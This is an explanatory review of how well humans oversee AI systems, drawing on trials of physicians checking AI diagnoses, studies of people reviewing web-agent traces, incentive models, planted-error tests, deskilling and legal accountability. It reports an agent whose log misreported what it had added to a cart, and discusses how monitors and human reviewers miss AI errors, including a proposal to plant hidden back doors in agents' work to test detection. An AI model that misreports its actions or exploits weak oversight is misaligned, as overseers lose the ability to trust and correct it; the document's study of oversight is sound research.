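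The gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone was smaller in a trial that made their disagreements more visible. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after forming their own view, and 85% when they could use it from the start. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), based on only 30 responses. The AI was probably more capable than the physicians, and those who used it came close to its score but did not exceed it.

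In the group that consulted the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But Everett and colleagues found that the AI's assessment in this group was sometimes influenced by the physician's, even though they had told it to analyse the case independently first. A physician could then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating her opinion.

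An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, found no clear benefit from giving physicians access to a language model, though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with or without access to it. The three trials used cases of different difficulty and showed physicians the AI's answers in different ways, so they don't show which presentation works best. Physicians with AI did not do better than the AI alone in any of the three.

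### Errors planted in the work

Stronger systems make too few errors for a small trial to show how often reviewers accept those errors. Researchers therefore plant errors or use work with known errors.

Some American hospitals use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed the errors in all four, yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

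The AI was probably not more competent than the physicians reviewing its work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians at a large rural health system. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the AI drafts in that study often missed the clinical context and needed editing. Biro's physicians were answering the kind of question they answer every day, and most could presumably have recognised the errors with more time or suspicion. A supervisor who knows less than the AI would probably find even fewer errors than they did.

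Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

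That difference is an average over all six cases. If the AI's advice did no harm in the three cases where it was sound, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The sabotaged AI was wrong half the time, so it was almost certainly less competent than the physicians who relied on it.

Both groups in the Pakistan trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made their decisions less accurate than they had been without advice. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely.

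*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured both kinds of failure in the same people. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column is an estimate for the later 40 mammograms, for which 70% of the suggested ratings were correct.

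| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Anyone who accepted every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The drop from the first column to the second is very large, and it is the usual evidence for automation bias. But the first column also shows that every group departed from right suggestions nearly a fifth of the time. The inexperienced radiologists lost more accuracy this way than they gained by rejecting wrong suggestions, so they would have done better to accept everything. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as they would have by accepting everything, because they caught many more wrong suggestions than the inexperienced radiologists but rejected almost as many right ones.

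The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't establish whether the radiologists or the imaginary AI would have been more accurate alone. Real products may also be wrong less often than the imaginary AI, which was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. As suggestions improve, it becomes harder for reviewers to do better than they would by accepting every one. If 90% of the suggestions had been right and the very experienced radiologists had behaved in the same way, they would have scored about 79%, compared with 90% if they had accepted every suggestion without looking at the images.

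Experience also protected radiologists from automation bias in another study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used written breast-imaging cases to compare residents at two levels of training. The more advanced group had about a tenth the odds of automation bias, though the sample was small. This is encouraging for expert supervisors, but a supervisor who knows less than the AI is more like the less advanced residents.

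Seeing the AI's reasoning may not help reviewers either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a biased AI answer often kept their diagnosis or changed it for the worse. When the researchers then showed them how the AI had reached its answer, the physicians did no better. The estimates are very imprecise, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

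### Errors the reviewer can check against something

Reviewers do much better when they have something to compare the work with. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The software understood medicine less well than the reviewers did. When it mishears a word, the sentence often stops making sense, and a reader who knows medicine can see that something is wrong.

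Firsthand knowledge of the case can also help reviewers catch errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is only one error in one draft, though, and a splint is easier to picture than the date of an old blood test.

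Missing information is harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-written clinical notes, collects the published figures. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions. In another, 12 radiologists looked for missing words in reports and found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The radiologists' task was easier than noticing that a note never mentions an allergy, because a missing "no" before "fracture" can clash with the rest of the report.

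Biro's physicians found omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each, so omissions aren't always harder to find. These rates all come from different tasks, and none of the studies measured whether the AI would have found more of the errors than the reviewers did.

An AI can also be the better writer and still need someone to check its facts. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays written by physicians or by an AI. The AI's summaries needed over 20% fewer edits to reach the required standard, which suggests the AI was more competent at drafting them. Attending physicians rated both sets of edited summaries equal in overall quality but found somewhat more confabulations in the AI's, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale.

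Most of these confabulations were minor, such as events in the wrong order. Still, the residents had let through errors that they could have caught by checking the medical record. A busy reader may see less reason to open the record when the summary is polished, though the study didn't test this.

### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent may take dozens of steps on several websites before it gives an answer. Its supervisor usually gets a trace, a record of the steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants, on how well people find errors with such a record.

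The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. The user can edit its plan and can take over the browser at any time, but must approve any step that can't be reversed.

Employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, took part in the first study. They had the system do three tasks at once, as a busy supervisor might. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. Another was to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and 5 of 10 attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant recipes.

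The simplest task, ordering a pizza, failed only once in nine attempts. In that attempt, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser, also on the screen, showed only two. The participant was allowed to intervene and had evidence of the error, but read the log and believed it.

Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter versions. In their second study, people used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether the answer to a finished task was correct. Those given a flowchart of the agent's process found the fewest errors, and those given a summary organised around the task's requirements found the most. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's approach was reasonable. The flowchart showed the agent's plan more clearly than it showed prices, which can be wrong even when the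 plan is sensible.

The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations), although 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement. Participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old interface, by 0.85 standard deviations. A company that surveyed its reviewers might therefore conclude that the new design had improved oversight, when reviewers were mainly faster and more confident.

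The agent wasn't more competent than these participants. Anyone who can use a website can look up the price of an aquarium ticket, and a careful person would have avoided several of the agent's mistakes. Participants missed them because checking was tedious and because they sometimes changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer. With enough patience, they could have repeated the task by hand and compared the results, which the payroll manager can't do with her overtime code.

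## What keeps reviewers checking when errors are rare?

Reviewers find it hard to stay patient when they almost never find an error. Suppose the payroll manager's agent now classifies 99 shifts in 100 correctly. She can judge each shift herself, but if she spends a morning carefully checking 100 of them, she will find about one error, and the payroll would have been nearly as accurate if she had approved them all unread. Her company has to give her a reason to check. It also needs her to stay good enough at the work to catch errors, but she gets little practice when the agent does nearly all of it.

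### Paying for accuracy

The obvious incentive is to pay reviewers for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version, and a simple case of its model shows where the money goes.

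The agent is wrong with probability *p*. The manager chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, and she finds and corrects an error with probability *e*. Effort costs her *e*²/2, which we can count in dollars, so checking a shift as thoroughly as possible costs her the equivalent of 50 cents. The company can't observe her effort, so it pays her a reward *R* for each correct final answer. If she never spoils a right answer, her expected payoff per shift is

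*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

She does best where a little more effort earns exactly what it costs, which is at *e* = *Rp*.

If the company wants her to catch half of the errors (*e* = 0.5), it must pay her $5 per correct answer when the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Her effort costs her 12.5 cents a shift in both cases. Nearly all of the money rewards her for the agent's accuracy. At $50 an answer, she earns $49.50 a shift on average by approving everything unread, and checking adds only 25 cents.

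Auditing a random sample of a reviewer's answers doesn't help, because the reward for each audited answer has to rise to make up for the answers nobody audits. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that depends linearly on the number of correct answers must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. A company could instead, for example, offer a large bonus for a perfect month or base pay on agreement with a second reviewer. But even with such schemes, if reviewers value each extra dollar equally, the minimum payment grows in proportion to log(1/*p*), which doubles as *p* falls from 10% to 1% and has no upper limit.

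The proof assumes that pay is never negative. If the company could fine the manager $50 for each wrong answer, she would have the same incentive, and the fines would average only 25 cents a shift. But few people would take a job where one missed error costs 400 times as much as the effort of checking a shift. The model also leaves out conscience and the fear of losing one's job, which surely keep many reviewers checking.

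In an online fact-checking experiment described in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, participants put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. That may be sensible if the AI is usually right when it is confident, but it also means confident mistakes get less scrutiny.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company could respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The last option often leaves more errors. In the example above, an agent that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 5% of shifts wrong after the manager catches half of its errors, while the better agent leaves 1% wrong with no checking.

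A more promising suggestion is to use AI whose weak spots are predictable. If all of the better agent's errors occur in the tenth of shifts that run past midnight, its error rate on those shifts is 10%. The company can then pay the manager $5 per correct answer on those shifts and approve the rest automatically.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, cases with a known error placed among the real ones. The company replaces the agent's answer with a wrong one on, say, 5% of shifts, and pays the manager $10 for each wrong answer she corrects. Her expected payoff from the scheme is 0.05 × 10 × *e* − *e*²/2, which is highest at *e* = 0.5. The agent's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so she makes the same effort however good the agent gets. The bonuses cost the company 25 cents a shift on average, instead of nearly $50. The company must also pay someone to prepare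 the planted cases and, before payday, correct any that she misses.

This works only if she can't recognise the planted cases without checking them. If they stand out, she can collect her bonuses and approve everything else unread. The company can plant errors by altering the agent's answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the agent would never make. Or it can reuse real mistakes that reviewers have already corrected, which look natural but may be scarce. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two. Their experiments simulate reviewers who respond to the bonus exactly as the model predicts, so they don't show how actual people would behave.

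Airports have more practical experience with this problem, because almost no passenger carries a gun or a bomb. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people missed a larger share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also raised fewer false alarms, decided more quickly that nothing was there, and looked at fewer objects in each image. The contracting model explains why a reviewer might choose to look less, but rarity may also change how people search without their choosing to.

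Many countries therefore require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system reveals at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The same paper reports that planted targets helped people search for rare objects in the laboratory. But airports have mainly used planted images to train and monitor staff, so it is less clear how much the images improve detection of real threats.

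Making planted threats look real is difficult even after years of practice. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a representative sample of planted images, and the ratings indicated visual artifacts in 24% of them. A screener who learns to spot the artifacts could score well on the planted images and still miss a real gun.

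Sentinel tasks also need a reviewer who can find the errors. Yin and colleagues assume that a reviewer making full effort catches every mistake, which is roughly plausible for overtime shifts but not for the payroll code that the manager can't read. Suppose a reviewer understands so little that she would catch only a tenth of the errors at full effort. With the same planted cases and $10 bonus, her effort falls to 0.05 because it so rarely earns the bonus, and she finds one error in 200. A $200 bonus would raise her to full effort, but she would still miss nine errors in ten.

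People can also work hard at the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have exposed the particular fault, and they were confident even though they missed defects with no visible symptoms. Paying them more might only have led to more generic checks.

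### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who can find the errors today may not be able to in five years if the AI does all of the work in between. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a worker who is less skilled than the AI but has to take over when it fails. The company decides what share of the work, *h*, to route through her instead of leaving it to the AI. The model has three other quantities that matter here:

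- *π* is the probability that the AI fails, so that she must do the task without it.
- *γ* is the rate at which her skill erodes when she leaves the work to the AI.
- *φ* is the rate at which she learns by staying involved.

Her skill erodes in proportion to *γ*(1 − *h*) and grows in proportion to *φπh*. The *π* in the second expression means that she learns from the work only to the extent that the AI sometimes fails and she gets to practise. Her skill holds steady when the two are equal, which happens at

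*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*).

As *π* falls, the denominator shrinks and *h* rises. A more reliable AI gives her less practice, so she has to take part in more of the work to keep the same skill.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) applies the formula to radiology with *φ* = 0.40, *γ* = 0.45 and *π* = 0.10, and finds that radiologists would need to work through 92% of cases themselves. These values are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements. The paper also considers the case where radiologists learn something from checking a correct AI answer. The table keeps the same *φ* and *γ* and varies the other assumptions.

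| AI fails in | Share needed if only failures teach | Share needed if checking a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of cases | 79% | 63% |
| 10% of cases | 92% | 67% |
| 1% of cases | 99% | 69% |

In the second column, almost no labour can be saved when the AI is reliable. In the third, the share is much lower and hardly depends on the AI's reliability. If a correct answer were as informative as a failure, the share would be 53% at any failure rate.

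Bauer favours the pessimistic assumption and cites the experiment in which wrong AI ratings sharply lowered radiologists' accuracy on mammograms. But that experiment didn't measure what the radiologists learned from the images. A radiologist who reads a scan with the AI switched off and later sees the biopsy result presumably learns from it whether or not the AI would have been right. The formula therefore probably overstates how much work people must do themselves. It is more convincing as a warning that organisations can't rely on the AI's failures to keep reviewers in practice, and must deliberately provide more practice as failures get rarer.

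When errors are rare, an organisation may have good financial reasons not to keep its reviewers in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates organisations that pay for every error they miss and choose how much practice to give their reviewers. In the model, an organisation that expects fewer failures has less use for its reviewers' skill, so it invests less in maintaining it. With a weak automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first breaks down. With a strong checker, the organisation provides no routine practice, and it catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first breaks down.

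The organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors over the long run, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. Giving up the skill can be a reasonable choice for a company that cares about its average error rate and can tolerate a bad month, but it is a poor choice for a hospital that needs competent readers on the day the software fails.

#### What happened to the endoscopists

There is little direct evidence on skill loss, and most of the discussion concerns one study. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to detect suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found an adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI.

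*Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in the mix of patients is harder to rule out, because nobody randomly assigned the colonoscopies to the two periods. Bauer adds that later correspondence disputed whether the AI had caused the fall, and that the paper now carries a correction.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

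| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. They cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI support. A doctor with that habit might search less actively whenever the AI is off, more from inattention than from lost knowledge, and recover once she no longer expects its help.

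But the Norwegian trial was too small to exclude a real decline. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

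Colonoscopy is also a mild test of the theory, because the doctor still steers the instrument and watches the whole examination. A manager who only approves overtime decisions gets far less practice than the doctor does. The risk may be even greater for people who haven't yet learned the work. Singh, Ghosh and Dai cite an experiment in which programmers who relied on AI while learning a new software library were later worse at reading and debugging code on their own. A company that trains its next reviewers this way could end up with supervisors who never learned the skills they need to check the work.

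#### Requiring practice

Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for airline pilots, who need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every operator takes an annual test. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, calls for structured practice without AI in office work. The payroll manager could, for example, classify the first 50 shifts of each month before she sees the agent's answers.

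Requiring practice helps only if it exercises the right skill. An autopilot can do much of the flying between take-off and landing. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged pilots to fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often they did.

### Measuring whether the review is real

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors and count how many they find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies that use AI agents in their own research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all of the agents' work and report the share that neither AI monitors nor staff caught. The proposal has a precedent in American laboratories, which face sanctions unless they test, alongside patients' samples, some whose results are known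 but not disclosed to them.

The organisation must count false alarms as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every planted error. Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard index,

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who finds 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work scores 1.64. One who finds 79% and wrongly flags 20% also scores 1.64. The second reviewer is more suspicious but no better at telling good work from bad. More suspicion may still be worthwhile if a missed error is expensive.

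A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If she finds 5 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could be between about 20% and 80%. If she finds 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but at a planting rate of 5% she has to review 2,000 cases to see 100 planted errors. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so a manager who spots every mistyped shift may still overlook records that the code skips.

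A second round of testing can help separate inattention from incompetence. The company gives the reviewer similar cases with plenty of time, and tells her that about half contain an error. If she now finds most of the kinds of errors she used to miss, she has the skill, and a bonus or a lighter workload may help. If she still misses them, her oversight of those kinds of errors is nominal however hard she tries, and the company needs to train her or find another reviewer.

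Review time is easier to record but less informative. Someone who approves a 7,000-word log after 20 seconds can't have read it, but someone who spends an hour on it may have understood nothing, like the participants who ran generic checks on the coding agent. A fall in review time is also ambiguous, since the new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested helped people find errors faster without making them noticeably more accurate.

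Overrides are informative only if someone checks whether they were right. A specialist can re-examine each one, along with a random sample of approvals to see what the reviewer missed. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, 100 approvals will contain on average no more than about one error, so the company needs either a large sample or planted errors.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching errors. Suppose the agent gets 10 of 1,000 shifts wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 10, a rate of 1%. A reviewer who rejects 10 shifts at random has the same rate, but she will probably find none of the errors and reject 10 correct shifts. If the manager's rate drops from 5% to 1% over a year, planted errors can help explain why. If she found 80% of comparable planted errors at both the start and the end of the year, the agent has probably improved. If her detection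 rate fell from 80% to 15%, much of the drop in overrides probably comes from errors she no longer catches.

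## Who is accountable for an error the approver could not have caught?

A reviewer who misses planted errors even with plenty of time has probably already approved much real work, and eventually an error she couldn't see will injure somebody. People will then ask who is accountable, which can mean at least four things: who must explain the decision, who deserves blame for it, who owes compensation, or who can prevent a repeat.

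Suppose an oncologist must choose between two standard courses of chemotherapy. Her hospital has bought an AI system that predicts from several hundred blood and genetic measurements which course will work better, and in trials it chose better than oncologists did. The system recommends the second course for one patient. The oncologist checks the dose and the patient's allergies and other drugs, finds nothing wrong and signs. But since its last update, the software has misread one blood result whenever it comes from a particular brand of laboratory analyser, and this patient should have had the first course. The second permanently damages the nerves in the patient's hands, and the tumour keeps growing.

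The patient can fairly expect an explanation from the oncologist, who can say why both courses were reasonable and that she followed the software's choice. The oncologist can't explain why the software made that choice, but the developer's engineers may be able to if the system kept a record of the values it read.

Who deserves blame depends on what happened before the oncologist signed. If a hospital manager skipped the usual test of the update to save a week, he probably deserves more blame than the oncologist. If the hospital and the developer both tested it with reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves any. The hospital's insurer could compensate the patient for the damage to her hands even if nobody was at fault.

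The developer can prevent a repeat by correcting the software everywhere, and the hospital can switch it off. The oncologist can only report the case and stop using the software for her own patients. If the hospital only disciplines her, the software will keep making the same error.

### Blame without knowledge or control

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we blame people for what they do voluntarily, and that force or ignorance can make an act involuntary. Many philosophers still hold that blame requires some knowledge of what one is doing and some control over it. The oncologist controlled whether she signed, but she had no evidence about which plans were wrong, so she couldn't have used that control to stop only the bad ones.

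Ignorance isn't always an excuse. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. Likewise, the oncologist would be to blame if she had deleted, unread, a warning from the developer about the analyser. But as the case stands, no amount of care on the day would have revealed the error.

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. But while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, the human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for something they barely controlled.

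One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

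Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish also points to a US federal rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

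In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal took a very different view of that crash. It convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, or just under €1,000 per death. The ruling may not stand, since both companies said they would appeal and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023. Airbus (2026) objected that the decision contradicted the investigating judges, who had dismissed the case in 2019.

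Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered nothing. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already established the cause. Elish also notes that the technician could have learned of the fault only from patients' reports of pain.

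The oncologist knew as little as that technician, but she is easier to blame because she signed the plan. The patient's family will find her name under the decision in the file and nothing about the analyser.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. The idea is also easy to apply too widely. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls the safety driver a "liability sponge", because prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide while Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family. Uber does seem to have been treated leniently, since its software had misidentified the pedestrian and the car's own automatic braking was off. But the driver had been streaming a television show and could probably have braked in time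 by watching the road, whereas the oncologist could have studied the plan all day without finding the error.

### Could she have refused to sign?

A critic may reply that the oncologist accepted responsibility when she took the job. She knew she couldn't check the software's choice, nobody coerced her, and the hospital pays her partly to answer for her decisions. If inability to check were a complete excuse, supervisors could avoid blame by learning as little as possible about the systems they approve.

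The reply is a good argument for making the approver explain the decision, and perhaps for making her pay. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor did nothing wrong. But she isn't to blame for the default, and we would hesitate to enforce the guarantee if she had signed it under threat.

Whether the oncologist could refuse depends on the hospital. If she can send any plan to a panel of specialists and get an answer by the next day, she has a real choice, and she is to blame if she signs despite a serious doubt. If the hospital gives her 40 plans a day and replaces doctors who fall behind, she could lose her job for refusing, and another doctor would sign the same plans. Most of the blame for careless approvals then belongs to the people who set the quota. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With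 Humans in the Loop*, argues that the right to override an AI must work in practice, and that agencies should test whether scrutiny is realistic under time pressure.

In a small hospital with no specialist to ask, refusing the AI's choice might also be the wrong decision. Since the AI chooses better than the approver does, approving is the best she can do for each patient, and we can hardly blame her for that decision when one of them is unlucky.

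Professionals can also face blame whichever way they decide. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. If they override it and a child dies, people accuse them of ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people accuse them of enforcing bias. Medical Economics reports that the management researcher Shefali Patil sees physicians in a similar "no-win" position, fully accountable for tools they may not understand.

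A supervisor can respond by checking everything. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot project in which clinicians kept authorship of AI-drafted reports. They had a professional responsibility to verify each report completely even though the AI was very accurate, which limited the time it could save. Those clinicians were at least able to check the reports, whereas the oncologist would have to repeat an analysis of several hundred measurements that she isn't trained to do.

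The approver is to blame if she signs something false. If the form reads "I have independently verified this treatment choice", her signature is misleading even when the plan is right. She could honestly sign a statement that she had checked the dose, the allergies and the patient's wishes, and had relied on the software for the choice of drugs.

### How courts treat medical supervisors

American malpractice law mostly concerns compensation, and it already has rules for harm that one clinician causes under another's authority. To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach injured her. *Professional Liability Pertinent to Graduate Medical Education* (2016) explains that an attending physician can be liable for a resident's mistake in two ways. The attending may have supervised negligently, for example by failing to come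 when the resident called. Or a court may hold the attending vicariously liable, which means she is legally responsible for the resident's negligence even if she did nothing wrong. Courts look at how much control she had over the resident's work, and they often hold the hospital vicariously liable as well.

The oncologist would have a good defence against a claim of negligent supervision. If no reasonable oncologist could have found the error, she didn't breach her duty by missing it. Signing the plan unread would have been a breach, but reading it wouldn't have prevented the injury. The more nominal a supervisor's oversight is, the harder it is to prove that her carelessness caused any harm. The patient's lawyer would probably argue instead that she shouldn't have accepted the task, since a doctor who isn't competent to do something is supposed to refer the patient to someone who is. That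 argument is weak if no available doctor is more competent than she is.

Vicarious liability doesn't fit AI easily, because it holds one party liable for another's negligence, and software isn't a legal person that can be negligent. The related rule of negligent selection may be more useful. Under it, a physician or manager who hires a nurse practitioner can be liable if there were warning signs in the applicant's past. A hospital that buys diagnostic software without checking its record of errors has arguably made the same mistake.

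Courts have tended to hold residents to the standard of an attending in the same specialty, according to *Professional Liability Pertinent to Graduate Medical Education*. This protects patients, and it gives residents a reason to ask for help and attendings a reason to supervise well. The case law is thin, though, and some courts have been more lenient. In *Jistarri v. Nappi* (1988), a Pennsylvania court expected more of an orthopaedic resident than of a general practitioner, but less than of a fully trained specialist.

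A court could apply a version of the stricter rule to AI by comparing the software's choice of treatment with what a competent specialist would have chosen. A patient shouldn't have to accept worse care because software made the choice. The risk of a lawsuit might lead the developer to make the software flag uncertain cases.

#### The captain of the ship

Courts once made surgeons liable for the mistakes of nearly everyone in the operating room. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an intern employed by the hospital had injured a newborn's eyes with silver nitrate drops. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a jury could make the obstetrician pay, because a surgeon is in charge of the people in the operating room as a captain is in charge of everyone on a ship. One practical reason for this "captain of the ship" doctrine was that many hospitals were charities, which courts then protected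 from lawsuits, so the patient might get nothing if the surgeon didn't pay.

The doctrine lost much of its purpose once patients could sue charitable hospitals. In *Tonsic v. Wagner* (1974), the Pennsylvania court allowed a patient to hold the hospital liable too after a surgical team left a clamp inside the patient. The Supreme Court of Texas rejected the doctrine altogether in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), a case about a sponge left in a patient. It held that a surgeon is liable for hospital nurses' mistakes only if he had the right to control the details of the work in question. Some states kept versions of the older rule, but courts have increasingly based liability on actual control. A surgeon who formally supervises a nurse anaesthetist therefore doesn't automatically answer for the anaesthetic. Studies of states that dropped this supervision found no visible effect on patients'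 outcomes.

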